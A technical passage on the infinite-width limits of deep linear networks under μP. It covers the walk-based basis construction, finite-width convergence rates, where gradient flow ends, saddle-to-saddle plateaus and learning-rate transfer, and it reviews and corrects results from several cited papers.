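*On the Surprising Effectiveness of Large Learning Rates under Standard Width Scaling* measures how the convergence rate changes during training by comparing networks of widths 64 to 65,536 with their limits over 100 random seeds. The finite model and the limit start from the same output, so the comparison measures only the deviation that builds up during training. Networks under μP approached their limit faster than networks under NTP or the standard scaling. With weight decay, which shrinks the weights a little at every step, the convergence exponent for NTP and the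 standard scaling fell late in training, but only at the larger learning rate. For those scalings, a rate measured early in training can therefore overstate the rate later on.

### More inputs

The number of examples matters little on its own, because the data enter each step only through the d numbers in ξ. The input dimension matters more, because the initial error is √(d/m), which does not shrink if d grows in proportion to m. For example, with an input dimension of 10,000 and 10,000 neurons per layer, the initial predictor has a typical length of 1, the same as for any other equal d and m.

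The basis also eventually has too many vectors for all of them to be perpendicular. After κ steps it contains (d + 1)(κ + 1) vectors, about half of them in each hidden layer. For ten inputs and m = 1,000, the first layer has 1,001 basis vectors after 181 steps, but at most 1,000 vectors can be perpendicular in a 1,000-dimensional space. This has little effect when d is small, because the coefficients of the later vectors are tiny. When d is close to m, the columns of U alone span almost the whole space before training starts, and the terms that vanish for fixed d stay in the equations.

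### Truncating the limit instead of widening the network

The truncation error decays exponentially, so approximating the deterministic limit network takes much less computation than approximating the random one. We can measure the difference by repeating the earlier hand calculation, with one input, target slope 1 and τ = 0.1, but keeping only the first few neurons of each hidden layer of the limit network. The initial middle matrix is then the upper left corner of Λ.

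| Neurons kept per hidden layer | λ after three steps | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.286 | 0.41 |
| 2 | 0.6906 | 0.0065 |
| 3 | 0.6971 | 0.00001 |
| 4 or more | 0.6971 | 0 |

Two neurons capture most of the dynamics, but a single neuron does badly because the only entry of Λ it keeps is zero. The first and last layers therefore cannot learn until the middle weight has changed.

If the random network's error after three steps is still close to its one-step value of 0.86/√m, it needs about 18,000 neurons per layer to match the two-neuron network and more than seven billion to match the three-neuron network. The random network converges slowly because it estimates quantities such as |U|²/m by averaging over samples. The truncated network starts with their exact limits, so its only error comes from the rungs it leaves out.

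### Predicting the size of the fluctuations

A rate gives the power of m but not the constant in front. Physicists compute such constants by expanding around the infinite-width limit. Bordelon and Pehlevan did this for nonlinear networks in *Dynamics of Finite Width Kernel and Prediction Fluctuations* (2023), starting from DMFT. Their expansion covers fluctuations in both the predictions and the kernels.

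According to *Dynamics of Finite Width Kernel and Prediction Fluctuations*, earlier attempts had overlooked the effect of prediction fluctuations on the kernels, without which the equations do not close when the network learns features. The one-input linear network shows the effect directly. After the first step, the squared length of the last layer, divided by m, is

$$v+2s\,\lambda^m(0)+s^2q .$$

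The middle term contains the initial prediction. If the target is positive and large compared with λ^m(0), a network that starts with a positive λ ends the first step with a longer last layer than one that starts with a negative λ of the same size. The longer last layer makes the other two layers change faster at the next step, which changes the prediction again. Under NTP, the corresponding term vanishes as the width grows, so the kernel fluctuations stay essentially as they were at the start.

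Chizat and colleagues point out that the infinite-width DMFT equations were derived formally, without controlling the error terms, and the same caution applies to an expansion built on them. Their theorem controls the errors but gives no numerical value for C. The one-step formula above controls the errors and gives a numerical constant, but only for one input and one step. In principle, the expansion behind this formula works for any fixed number of steps in the linear network, because every fluctuation of order 1/√m comes from the basis errors, but the number of terms grows quickly.

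### Learning rates that carry over to larger widths

A convergence rate for the predictor also has consequences for tuning. *A Proof of Learning Rate Transfer under μP* considers deep linear networks in which only the middle matrices train. With n_mid middle matrices, the output after one step is a polynomial of degree n_mid in the learning rate η. *A Proof of Learning Rate Transfer under μP* proves that the coefficient of η^k shrinks at least as fast as m^(−(k−1)/2), so only the linear term survives and the loss becomes a parabola in η. If y is the vector of targets for n examples and K is the matrix of inner products of the inputs, divided by d, the minimum of the parabola is at

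$$\eta_\infty=\frac{n}{n_{\rm mid}}\;\frac{y^\top K y}{|Ky|^2}.$$

The best learning rate at width m differs from η_∞ by order 1/√m.

The result is easy to check for three weight matrices and one example with x² = 1. The first update to the single middle matrix changes the slope from λ^m(0) to λ^m(0) + η(σ − λ^m(0))uv, so the best learning rate is exactly 1/(uv). This rate converges to 1 as m grows, with a standard deviation of about 2/√m. A learning rate tuned at m = 1,000 is therefore typically within 6 per cent of the best rate at infinite width, and one tuned at m = 100 within 20 per cent. The explicit convergence rate covers only the first step. For later steps, the paper proves only that the best learning rate converges.

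### Residual networks, where depth adds to the width

The most detailed recent bounds for networks that learn features concern residual networks with L layers of M neurons and a hidden state of D numbers. Chizat (2025), in *The Hidden Width of Deep ResNets*, shows that with high probability, after a fixed number of gradient steps, the output differs from its limit by at most

$$O\!\left(\frac1L+\frac1{\sqrt{LM}}\right)$$

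when D is fixed. The first term comes from replacing a continuous depth by L discrete layers, as in any numerical solution of a differential equation. The second is a sampling error, like the 1/√m of the linear network, but with the total number of neurons LM in place of the width. Earlier work had 1/√M instead, which suggested that every layer must be wide.

A network with one neuron per layer still converges as it gets deeper, since the layers' small corrections average out. Chizat trained networks for 100 steps and found that 0.15/L + 0.22/√(LM) fits the measured errors, where L is the number of layers and M is the number of neurons per layer. The formula gives 0.024 for 100 layers of one neuron each, and 0.004 for 100 layers of 100 neurons each.

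Extra layers do not give a plain linear network this benefit. Each layer multiplies the signal by a matrix instead of adding a correction to it, and the coordinates of the initial predictor have variance 1/m at any depth.

For layers built from two-layer perceptrons (a matrix, an activation function and a second matrix), Chizat also tracks how the error depends on the dimension D. If D is at most proportional to M and training clips large gradients, the sampling error becomes √(D/(LM)). This has the same form as the linear network's initial error √(d/m), with LM in place of the width m. For D = M = 1,000 and L = 100, the sampling error is 0.1 up to a constant factor, ten times the depth term. D is still finite in the limit used for this bound. Letting D grow as well adds an error of order 1/√D, according to a companion paper.

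The same analysis covers lazy training, in which each layer's correction is α times larger. The distance to the linearised limit is then at most of order

$$\frac1\alpha+\frac1L+\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{LM}} .$$

Increasing α brings the network closer to linear behaviour but amplifies the sampling noise. The best compromise is α = (LM)^(1/4), which leaves an error of order (LM)^(−1/4). For a deep network with 10,000 neurons, this error is about 0.1 up to constants, compared with 0.01 for the sampling error at α = 1. The constants in all these bounds depend on the number of gradient steps, so how long a finite network stays close to its limit is an open question here too.

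## Where training ends

The limit network describes any fixed number of steps, but in practice training continues until the loss stops falling. Two questions remain: whether the loss reaches its minimum, and which predictor training selects when several fit the data equally well. Chizat and colleagues answer both for the square loss in continuous time. They send the width to infinity first and the step size to zero second, which gives gradient flow on the limit network:

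$$\dot A=-(\Lambda+G)^\top B\,\xi^\top,\qquad \dot G=-B\,(A\xi)^\top,\qquad \dot B=-(\Lambda+G)A\,\xi .$$

The dots are time derivatives. As before, ξ = Σ(λ − λ*) for the square loss, where Σ is the average of xxᵀ over the data. From here on, λ* is the minimum-norm solution. For example, if the only data point is x = (1, 2) with y = 5, every λ with λ₁ + 2λ₂ = 5 fits it, including (5, 0) and (3, 1), and the shortest is λ* = (1, 2). In general, λ* is the only minimizer that is a linear combination of the inputs. Adding to λ* a component perpendicular to all the inputs leaves every prediction on the data unchanged and makes the vector longer.

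### All layers grow by the same amount

The output is proportional to each layer when the other two are fixed, so rescaling any one layer has the same effect on the loss. In gradient flow this gives the three layers a common growth rate:

$$\frac{d}{dt}|A|^2=\frac{d}{dt}|B|^2=\frac{d}{dt}\big(|\Lambda+G|^2-|\Lambda|^2\big)=-2\,\lambda\cdot\xi .$$

The third expression subtracts |Λ|² because Λ contains infinitely many ones, so its squared norm is infinite. The remainder, 2 tr(ΛᵀG) + |G|², starts at zero. In the earlier hand calculation, the squared norms of A and B rise by 0.0571 after two steps, and this expression rises by 0.0570. The difference comes from the finite step size.

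For the square loss, the growth rate is at most ½ λ*·Σλ*, so the layers cannot blow up in finite time and the flow exists for all t.

A stronger law holds for whole matrices. The difference

$$AA^\top-(\Lambda+G)^\top(\Lambda+G)$$

does not change during training, and neither does (Λ + G)(Λ + G)ᵀ − BBᵀ. The common "balanced" assumption sets both differences to zero at the start. With one output, balance forces every layer to have rank one and the same norm. The predictor then obeys an equation of its own,

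$$\dot\lambda=-|\lambda|^{4/3}\Big(I+2\,\frac{\lambda\lambda^\top}{|\lambda|^2}\Big)\xi ,$$

and nothing else about the weights matters.

The limit network cannot be balanced, because A has rank d while Λ has infinite rank. Balance would also keep training from starting at λ = 0, since every weight would be zero, but the limit network's predictor leaves λ = 0 at speed 3|ξ|. Finite-width networks with independent random weights are not balanced either because, as Chizat and colleagues point out, the two matrices that balance requires to be equal are independent of each other.

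### The predictor stays in the span of the inputs

Let v be a unit vector perpendicular to every input in the data. A symmetry implies that λ·v = 0 throughout training.

The reflection T = I − 2vvᵀ reverses v and leaves every input unchanged, so λ and Tλ have the same loss. Reflecting the input space also replaces each J_k by J_kT. In the coordinates of the limit network, this applies a fixed reflection S₁ to the first hidden layer and S₂ to the second. Multiplication by Λ moves J_k to J_(k+1) and J_(k−1) without mixing its columns, so S₂ΛS₁ = Λ. The starting values are also symmetric, because S₁A(0)T = A(0), S₂B(0) = B(0) and G(0) = 0. The reflected path (S₁AT, S₂GS₁, S₂B) therefore solves the same equations from the same starting point. This solution is unique, so the two paths coincide. Hence λ = Tλ, so λ·v = 0.

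This argument does not depend on the square loss or small steps. It also covers mini-batch gradient descent, as long as v is perpendicular to the inputs in every batch.

Chizat and colleagues prove the proposition differently, by showing that four quantities that start at zero stay at zero. Their calculation uses the identity ΛᵀΛA(0)v = A(0)v, which is false. Λ moves a coordinate from J_0 to J_1, and Λᵀ then moves it to both J_0 and J_2, so the product has an extra term on J_2. Repairing the calculation would require similar quantities for every J_k. The proposition is still true, because the symmetry argument covers every J_k at once.

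The result depends on where training starts. Chizat and colleagues show this with a network that has two weight matrices, two inputs and one example, x = (1, 0) with y = 0. Its predictor is λ = Pz, where P is a 2 by 2 matrix and z has two entries, and the loss is ½λ₁². Take

$$P(0)=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad z(0)=\begin{pmatrix}0\\1\end{pmatrix},\qquad \lambda(0)=\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix}.$$

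The flow starts with velocity (−3, −1), so λ₂ moves immediately, even though the predictor starts in the span of the single input and the loss does not depend on λ₂. The flow ends at λ = (0, −0.41), which fits the example exactly, but the minimum-norm solution is (0, 0).

The cause is an overlap between the two inputs. The first input's weights are the first row of P, (1, 1), and the second input's are (1, 0). These weight vectors have inner product 1, so changing z to correct the output on the first input also changes the output on the second. In the limit network, different input directions do not overlap, because A(0)ᵀA(0) is the identity. At finite width they overlap slightly, because UᵀU/m differs from the identity by about 1/√m.

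### Exponential convergence

The predictor moves according to

$$\dot\lambda=-R\,\Sigma(\lambda-\lambda^*),\qquad R=A^\top(\Lambda+G)^\top(\Lambda+G)A+|B|^2A^\top A+|(\Lambda+G)^\top B|^2\,I .$$

The matrix R preconditions the descent by rescaling the gradient separately in each direction. Its three terms come from the last, middle and first layers. Each equals the identity at t = 0, so R starts at 3I.

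Let Δ = ½(λ − λ*)·Σ(λ − λ*) be the amount by which the loss exceeds its minimum, and let z_min be the smallest nonzero eigenvalue of Σ. If R stays above rI for some fixed r > 0, then

$$\dot\Delta=-\xi\cdot R\,\xi\le -2\,r\,z_{\min}\,\Delta ,$$

and the loss converges exponentially. The proof therefore only has to stop R from shrinking to zero.

Wendin and Altafini review a general result about deep linear networks with the square loss, that every local minimum is global and every other critical point is a saddle. This does not exclude a path that ends at a saddle or one along which the weights grow forever. With one output, however, the saddles are easy to locate. Since λ = Aᵀ(Λ + G)ᵀB,

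$$|(\Lambda+G)^\top B|\ge\frac{|\lambda|}{|A|},\qquad\text{so}\qquad R\ge\frac{|\lambda|^2}{|A|^2}\,I .$$

At a saddle, Rξ = 0 with ξ ≠ 0, which requires λ = 0. R can therefore become small only if the predictor returns to zero or the first layer grows very large.

The early phase of the proof rules out a return to λ = 0. It keeps only the middle term of R, |B|²AᵀA, which starts at I. By the growth law, this term changes at most at a constant times |λ*|², so it stays above ½I until a time t₀ proportional to 1/|λ*|². Until then, Δ shrinks at least as fast as e^(−z_min t). At t₀ the loss is strictly below its value at λ = 0, and it never increases, so |λ| stays above a positive constant from then on.

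What remains is the growth of A. Its squared norm increases at a rate of at most a constant times √Δ, which for t ≥ t₀ gives

$$\dot\Delta\le-\frac{c\,\Delta}{d+C\int_0^t\sqrt{\Delta(u)}\,du}$$

for some constants c and C. This inequality bounds Δ in terms of its own past. A bootstrap argument inserts a weak bound on Δ, obtains a better one, and repeats.

| Round | Bound on Δ going in | Growth of \|A\|² | Bound on Δ coming out |
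|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Δ never increases | At most like t | Like t^(−ε) |
| 2 | Like t^(−ε) | At most like t^(1−ε/2) | Like e^(−c′t^(ε/2)) |
| 3 | Like e^(−c′t^(ε/2)) | Bounded | Exponential |

The exponent ε may be small. With ε = 0.2, the first-round bound guarantees each further tenfold reduction in Δ only after training 100,000 times as long, but this is enough to start the second round. By the third round, the integral of √Δ is finite, so the first layer stops growing and R stays above a fixed multiple of the identity.

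The exponential rate depends on |λ*|, the input dimension d, and the smallest and largest nonzero eigenvalues of Σ. The proof gives no usable number for it. For a single input with x² averaging to one, the rate can be calculated. Let σ be the target slope and q the integral of σ − λ over time. Expanding the flow in powers of q gives

$$\lambda=3q+8q^3+12.2\,q^5+\dots,\qquad R=3+24q^2+61q^4+\dots$$

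The same curve applies to every target, and training stops where λ = σ. For σ = 1, R rises from 3 to 5.2 and the squared norms of A and B rise from 1 to 1.25. For σ = 3, R reaches about 15. The remaining error σ − λ therefore falls like e^(−5.2t) near the end for σ = 1 and about e^(−15t) for σ = 3, while under NTP it falls like e^(−3t) for both targets.

### How much the theorem says

Ordinary linear regression, trained by gradient flow from λ = 0, also converges exponentially to the minimum-norm solution. Its velocity is −ξ, which is a combination of inputs, so λ stays in their span. Chizat and colleagues therefore say that their convergence result is not particularly impressive in itself. They include it to show that their description of the limit is precise enough to prove where training ends. The extra layers change the path and speed of training but not the endpoint. An infinitely wide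 linear network under μP thus generalizes as well as minimum-norm regression if both train to convergence, and they can differ only if training stops early.

Other linear architectures select different solutions. In a diagonal linear network, each input has its own chain of weights that never mixes with the others. *Gradient Flow Dynamics and Implicit Bias of Diagonal Linear Networks* (2026) shows that training such networks from vanishingly small initial weights minimizes a modified ℓ₁ norm. Earlier work had found that training minimizes the plain ℓ₁ norm, the sum of the absolute values of the entries, in the standard two-layer case. For the example with x = (1, 2) and y = 5, the solution with the smallest ℓ₁ norm is (0, 2.5), which ignores the first input, while the fully connected network ends at (1, 2). The symmetry argument fails for diagonal networks because a reflection generally mixes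 the inputs, which their separate chains do not allow.

The theorem covers only networks with one output trained on the square loss. Chizat and colleagues expect similar behavior for any uniformly convex loss, meaning one whose curvature stays above a positive constant. The restriction to one output matters more, because with several outputs the predictor is a matrix, which can be far from zero but still have low rank. The lower bound on R then fails in the missing directions, and saddles can appear at losses below the starting value. The theorem also applies only to the infinitely wide network, since the convergence in width is not uniform in time.

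### Scaling the starting point

Chizat and colleagues trained the limit network on ten Gaussian inputs and multiplied its predictor by a factor s. They used a step size of 0.001 to approximate gradient flow. Apart from a change in the time scale, scaling the predictor by s is equivalent to multiplying the initial weights of every layer by s^(1/3). For large s, the training path approached that of linear regression, and for small s, the loss stayed on a plateau before it fell. The endpoint was the same for every s. The training speeds are not directly comparable, because the step size was not tuned for each s.

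The one-input series explains both cases. With the factor s, training ends when the unscaled predictor reaches σ/s instead of σ. For s = 10 and σ = 1, R rises only from 3 to 3.03, so the dynamics are almost linear and training is lazy. For s = 0.001, the unscaled predictor has to reach 1,000 and R increases about ten thousandfold, so training is much slower at the start than at the end.

The length of the plateau follows from the form of the equations. While λ is small, ξ is almost constant, and each layer changes at a rate proportional to the product of the other two. If all the initial weights are ten times smaller, the initial s is 1,000 times smaller and these rates are a hundred times smaller, so the weights take about ten times as long to grow by the same factor.

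Here the width goes to infinity before s changes, so the initial predictor is exactly zero for every s. At finite width, s also multiplies the random initial predictor, which has typical length s√(d/m). With d = 10 inputs and s = 100, keeping this length at 0.1 requires ten million neurons per layer.

### A plateau followed by a turn

For small s, the network becomes nearly balanced during the plateau. The difference between AAᵀ and (Λ + G)ᵀ(Λ + G) is conserved, so if the weights start at a tenth of their usual size, the difference stays at a hundredth of its usual size. This is negligible once the weights have grown to order one. The balanced equation for λ then applies approximately, and its factor I + 2λλᵀ/|λ|² makes the predictor respond three times as strongly along its current direction as perpendicular to it.

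This matters when the inputs vary more in some directions than in others. If the variance is the same in every direction, the reflection argument applies to every v perpendicular to λ*, so λ moves along the straight line from zero to λ* and s affects only the timing. If the variances differ, λ first moves along Σλ*, the correlation between inputs and outputs, and turns toward λ* later.

In *The Impact of Anisotropic Covariance Structure on the Training Dynamics*, Watanabe, Karakida and Teramae (2026) studied this turn in a network with two weight matrices. Their inputs have variance 21 in one direction and 1 in all the others, and the cosine of the angle between the target and the high-variance direction is 0.3, so the angle between Σλ* and λ* is 64 degrees. They trained 50 hidden neurons on 10,000 examples with 30 inputs, starting from weights scaled by 0.00001. The loss stayed on a plateau,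 dropped sharply as the weights grew along Σλ*, and then, in a second phase, declined smoothly while the weights turned toward the target. They reduced the dynamics to two variables and showed that this second phase disappears when the variances are equal.

### Several outputs and learning in stages

With several outputs, small initial weights can produce a series of plateaus. A matrix-valued target is a sum of rank-one components, each with a strength given by its singular value. In 2013 Andrew Saxe, James McClelland and Surya Ganguli showed that these components evolve independently if the inputs have equal variance and the initial weights are balanced and aligned with the target. For three weight matrices, a component of strength σ_k grows according to

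$$\dot m_k=3\,(\sigma_k-m_k)\,m_k^{4/3}.$$

Suppose a target has components of strength 2 and 1, and the network's value for each starts at 0.001. The stronger component reaches half its final value at t ≈ 4.7 and the weaker one at t ≈ 9.1, so the loss falls in two steps with a plateau between them. A network with one output has only one component, so its loss falls in a single step.

Arthur Jacot and colleagues studied the same regime in 2021 for weights that are small but otherwise generic. *Gradient Flow Through Diagram Expansions* describes the resulting "saddle-to-saddle" pattern, in which the flow lingers near the saddle at zero, escapes, gets stuck near another saddle, and so on until it reaches a minimum.

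Gusev, Golikov and Yarotsky (2026), in *The Accuracy Well*, examined how this affects classification. They trained linear networks with the square loss, predicted the class with the largest output, and measured accuracy as the share of training examples classified correctly. In a typical run from small weights, accuracy rises while the loss has barely changed, drops around the time the loss starts to fall, and recovers much later. The early predictor is tiny but proportional to the full target, so it ranks the classes correctly. The strongest components then outgrow the rest and alone determine the ranking until the weaker ones catch up.

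Gusev and colleagues take the limits in the opposite order from Chizat and colleagues. They fix the width, let the initial weights shrink to zero, and then let the width grow. The order matters because the plateau becomes arbitrarily long as the initial weights shrink, which gives the random part of a finite network's initial predictor time to grow as well. If the width goes to infinity first, that random part has already vanished.

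One example isolates this effect. A network with two weight matrices learns a random assignment of p items to p labels, where some labels occur more often than others. In the limit where p and the width grow in a fixed ratio, accuracy rises to 100 per cent during training, falls to zero and, if the width exceeds about 0.63p, returns to 100 per cent permanently. The early predictor averaged over initial weights classifies every item correctly throughout, so the fall comes from finite-width fluctuations. Taking the width to infinity first, with p fixed, would remove the fall in accuracy.

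Gusev and colleagues prove the first two stages for networks with three weight matrices and independent Gaussian weights. With probability tending to one, the network first classifies like the full target and later like the target's strongest component alone, provided that this component is strictly stronger than the others. They prove recovery only for balanced and aligned weights. Recovery remains an open question for Gaussian weights because known convergence results do not rule out that the flow ends at a critical point of lower rank than the target.

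## Networks with more than three weight matrices

Chizat and colleagues prove their theorem for three weight matrices and extend the construction to deeper networks in the last section of their paper. The limit is still gradient descent on an infinitely wide linear network whose initial middle matrices contain only zeros and ones, but the basis changes. With two hidden layers, a vector can only move back and forth between them, so its starting point and number of crossings identify it. This information is no longer enough with three hidden layers, because a vector in the middle one can move to either of the others.

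Let the network have H hidden layers, numbered from 1 to H, and so H + 1 weight matrices. The earlier sections had H = 2. U maps the input to layer 1, and V maps layer H to the output. The matrix between layers ℓ and ℓ + 1 starts at m^(−1/2) Z_ℓ, where Z_1, …, Z_(H−1) are independent Gaussian matrices, and W_ℓ is m times the change in that matrix since the start. Every rescaled layer trains at the rate τ.

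### Walks through the layers

A walk is a sequence of neighbouring layers that starts in layer 1 or layer H. For example, 1232 starts in layer 1, goes up to layer 3 and comes back to layer 2. Each walk s has one basis vector, with one entry for each neuron in the layer where the walk ends. If the walk has M steps, the entry for neuron i is

$$\Psi_{s,i}=\frac{1}{m^{M/2}}\sum_{\substack{\text{chains of neurons along }s\text{, ending at }i,\\ \text{with no repeated neuron}}}\Big(\prod_{\text{steps}}Z\Big)\times(\text{start}).$$

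The chain starts from an entry of U(0) for walks from layer 1 and from an entry of V(0) for walks from layer H. A walk may return to a layer, but the chain must then use a new neuron. With d inputs, each walk from layer 1 has d columns, one per column of U(0).

Multiplying a basis vector by one layer's random matrix adds a step to its walk. If the last step came from the layer the vector is now entering, the product also contains the vector of the walk without that last step:

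$$\frac{1}{\sqrt m}Z_\ell\,\Psi_s\approx\begin{cases}\Psi_{s,\ell+1}+\Psi_{s^-}&\text{if }s\text{ arrived in layer }\ell\text{ from layer }\ell+1,\\ \Psi_{s,\ell+1}&\text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where s⁻ is s without its last step. The rule for Z_ℓᵀ is the same with the direction reversed. The extra term has the same cause as J_(k−1) in the three-matrix recursion. A vector that arrived from the other side last used a different, independent matrix, so it has no such term.

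For example, with H = 3, multiplying U(0) by Z_1, Z_2, Z_2ᵀ and Z_1ᵀ in turn, with a factor m^(−1/2) each time, gives

$$\Psi_1\to\Psi_{12}\to\Psi_{123}\to\Psi_{1232}+\Psi_{12}\to\Psi_{12321}+\Psi_{121}+\Psi_1 .$$

The result has three independent terms, so its entries have mean square 3. This agrees with random matrix theory, where 3 is the limiting average of the fourth power of the singular values of a product of two such matrices. For a single matrix, the corresponding average is 2.

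### The recursion at any depth

Let Λ_ℓ be the shift matrix for Z_ℓ. Its columns correspond to the walks that end in layer ℓ and its rows to those that end in layer ℓ + 1. An entry is one if one of its two walks extends the other by one step, and zero otherwise. Because this condition is symmetric in the two walks, the transpose of Λ_ℓ describes multiplication by Z_ℓᵀ.

Write Ψ^ℓ for the matrix whose columns are the basis vectors of layer ℓ, and expand the weights as U = Ψ¹A, W_ℓ = Ψ^(ℓ+1) G_ℓ (Ψ^ℓ)ᵀ and V = Ψ^H B. The forward pass computes coordinates a_1, …, a_H of the hidden layers, and the backward pass computes b_H, …, b_1:

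$$a_1=A,\quad a_{\ell+1}=(\Lambda_\ell+G_\ell)\,a_\ell,\qquad\qquad b_H=B,\quad b_\ell=(\Lambda_\ell+G_\ell)^\top b_{\ell+1}.$$

Training then follows

$$\begin{aligned}
A&\leftarrow A-\tau\,b_1\,\xi^\top,\\
G_\ell&\leftarrow G_\ell-\tau\,b_{\ell+1}\,(a_\ell\,\xi)^\top\qquad(1\le\ell\le H-1),\\
B&\leftarrow B-\tau\,a_H\,\xi,
\end{aligned}\qquad\qquad\lambda=a_H^\top B .$$

(The first line as printed in the paper lacks the factor ξ.) As with three weight matrices, this is gradient descent on the loss of a fixed network, whose layers are now A, Λ_1 + G_1, …, Λ_(H−1) + G_(H−1) and B.

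Chizat and colleagues give a formal argument here, not a full proof. They assume that the basis vectors are nearly orthonormal and satisfy the multiplication rule, with errors only slightly larger than 1/√m. They state that the methods of the three-matrix proof would justify this assumption, but do not write out the proof. The central count seems to carry over. In the three-matrix proof, a moment survives in the limit only if its chains pair up identically, and chains along different walks cannot be identical because they pass through different layers.

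*Tensor Programs IVb* proves, without this argument, that a μP limit exists for networks of any depth. In the limit, each random middle matrix becomes a linear operator acting on random variables. The walks add an explicit matrix for each operator in the linear case.

The reflection argument from the previous section also extends to any depth. The matrices Λ_ℓ lengthen and shorten walks but never mix the d columns that belong to one walk, so reflecting the input space leaves the limit network's starting point unchanged, and λ stays in the span of the inputs.

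### Four matrices and binary numbers

With three hidden layers, every second layer on a walk is layer 2, so it is enough to record the visits to layers 1 and 3. Chizat and colleagues encode this record as a binary number that starts with 1 and then has one digit for each of these visits before the current position, in order, with 0 for layer 1 and 1 for layer 3.

| Layer where the walk ends | Walk | Binary code | Number |
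|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 121 | 10 | 2 |
| 1 | 321 | 11 | 3 |
| 2 | 12 | 10 | 2 |
| 2 | 32 | 11 | 3 |
| 2 | 3212 | 110 | 6 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 123 | 10 | 2 |

Each layer has its own numbering. Layers 1 and 3 start at 1, but layer 2 starts at 2, because a walk that ends there has already visited at least one end layer.

Going from layer 1 to layer 2 adds the digit 0, which doubles the number, and going from layer 3 to layer 2 adds the digit 1. Taking back the last step before an end layer leaves the number unchanged. Writing Ψ^ℓ_j for vector number j of layer ℓ, the multiplication rule becomes

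$$\begin{aligned}
\tfrac{1}{\sqrt m}Z_1\Psi^1_j&\approx\Psi^2_j+\Psi^2_{2j}, &\qquad \tfrac{1}{\sqrt m}Z_2^\top\Psi^3_j&\approx\Psi^2_j+\Psi^2_{2j+1},\\
\tfrac{1}{\sqrt m}Z_1^\top\Psi^2_j&\approx\Psi^1_j+\Psi^1_{j/2}, &\qquad \tfrac{1}{\sqrt m}Z_2\Psi^2_j&\approx\Psi^3_j+\Psi^3_{(j-1)/2},
\end{aligned}$$

where a vector with a fractional number, or Ψ²₁, counts as zero.

The shift matrices follow directly. Column j of Λ_1 lists the vectors that make up Z_1Ψ¹_j, so it has ones in rows j and 2j. Column j of Λ_2 has ones in row j and, if j is odd, in row (j − 1)/2. The upper left corners are

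$$\Lambda_1=\begin{pmatrix}
0&0&0&0&0&0&\cdots\\
1&1&0&0&0&0&\cdots\\
0&0&1&0&0&0&\cdots\\
0&1&0&1&0&0&\cdots\\
\vdots&\vdots&\vdots&\vdots&\vdots&\vdots&\ddots
\end{pmatrix},\qquad
\Lambda_2=\begin{pmatrix}
0&0&1&0&0&0&0&\cdots\\
0&1&0&0&1&0&0&\cdots\\
0&0&1&0&0&0&1&\cdots\\
0&0&0&1&0&0&0&\cdots\\
\vdots&\vdots&\vdots&\vdots&\vdots&\vdots&\vdots&\ddots
\end{pmatrix}.$$

The matrices printed in the paper are the transposes of these, with an extra 1 in the top left corner, which corresponds to the nonexistent vector Ψ²₁. The printed versions cannot be right, because they make the initial predictor BᵀΛ_2Λ_1A equal to 1, while the initial predictor of a wide network under μP tends to zero. Removing the corner entries without transposing the matrices gives a network that never trains, because Λ_1A(0) and Λ_2ᵀB(0) are then both zero. With both corrections, the predictor starts at zero and changes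 during training. The paper's multiplication rules are correct, so the error is only in the matrices.

One training step by hand gives a further check. Take a single input with x² averaging to one, the square loss and target slope λ*, and let s = τλ*. Writing e_j for the coordinate vector with a one in position j, the first step gives

$$A=e_1+s\,e_3,\qquad B=e_1+s\,e_2,\qquad G_1=s\,e_3e_1^\top,\qquad G_2=s\,e_1e_2^\top .$$

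A second forward pass then produces

$$\begin{aligned}
a_1&=e_1+s\,e_3, &|a_1|^2&=1+s^2,\\
a_2&=e_2+2s\,e_3+s\,e_6, &|a_2|^2&=1+5s^2,\\
a_3&=e_2+3s\,e_1+2s\,e_3+s\,e_6, &|a_3|^2&=1+14s^2 .
\end{aligned}$$

The first two squared norms are the same as in the three-matrix network after its first step. The new predictor is a_3·B = 4s, so each of the four matrices contributes s.

### How fast the list of walks grows

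With three matrices and one input, A has at most κ + 1 nonzero coefficients after κ steps. With four, the number grows exponentially.

A walk can be divided into stretches between consecutive visits to the end layers. Training takes one step to create a stretch that crosses the whole network and two steps to create one that turns around in layer 2. For example, the first backward pass carries V(0) from layer 3 to layer 1 and adds Ψ₃₂₁ to U. At the next step, the forward pass multiplies Ψ₃₂₁ by Z_1, which undoes the move from layer 2 to layer 1 and leaves Ψ₃₂. Multiplying by Z_2 then gives Ψ₃₂₃. The number of walks that first appear at step c is therefore the number of ways to write c as an ordered sum of ones and twos, which is a Fibonacci number. Adding these numbers up gives the size of A.

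| Steps | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three matrices | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 21 |
| Four matrices | 1 | 2 | 4 | 7 | 12 | 20 | 28,656 |

Each further step multiplies the size by about 1.62, the golden ratio. After 20 steps, the nonzero block of G_1 has up to 28,655 rows and 17,710 columns, or about 500 million entries. Storing G_1 as a list of its 20 rank-one updates avoids storing all these entries, but the vectors in the list still grow exponentially. After 100 steps, A would have about 10²¹ coefficients. Deeper networks have more layers in which a walk can turn around, so A gains coefficients faster. With one input, it has up to H + 1 coefficients after two steps.

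Most of these coefficients are small early in training. With λ* = 1 and τ = 0.1, the four coefficients of B after two steps are 1.018, 0.16, 0.012 and 0.006, so dropping the longer walks would introduce little error at this point. Chizat and colleagues report that the truncation error decays exponentially, but only for three matrices.

The exponential growth comes from fixing the basis before training starts, and building it during training avoids this growth. *Tensor Programs VI* (Yang, Yu et al., 2023) does this for linear residual networks of growing depth. As in Gaussian conditioning, each product with a random matrix splits into a Gaussian vector and a combination of earlier vectors, and only the Gaussian vector joins the basis. For a single input and frozen input and output weights, the coefficients fit into an array with six indices: two for the training steps, two for the layers and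 two that separate forward from backward vectors. With T steps and L layers, the array has at most 4T²L² entries.

The same method works without residual connections. In the four-matrix network, each training step multiplies by Z_1, Z_2 and their transposes once each, so it adds at most four basis vectors. After 20 steps there are at most 82, including U(0) and V(0). The first hidden layer has up to 21 of them, no more than with three matrices.

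However, these Gaussian vectors are correlated. When the same matrix multiplies two vectors, the covariance of the products is the normalised inner product of those two vectors, which depends on the data, the step size and every earlier step. Yang and colleagues therefore have to update a table of covariances along with the coefficients. The walk basis is larger, but its matrices Λ_ℓ are known before training, so one can see that the limit is gradient descent on a fixed network.

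The computation required has also restricted tests of the nonlinear theory. When Yang and Hu compared their infinite-width limits with finite networks, they could not train the infinitely wide μP networks for very long.

### One step at any depth

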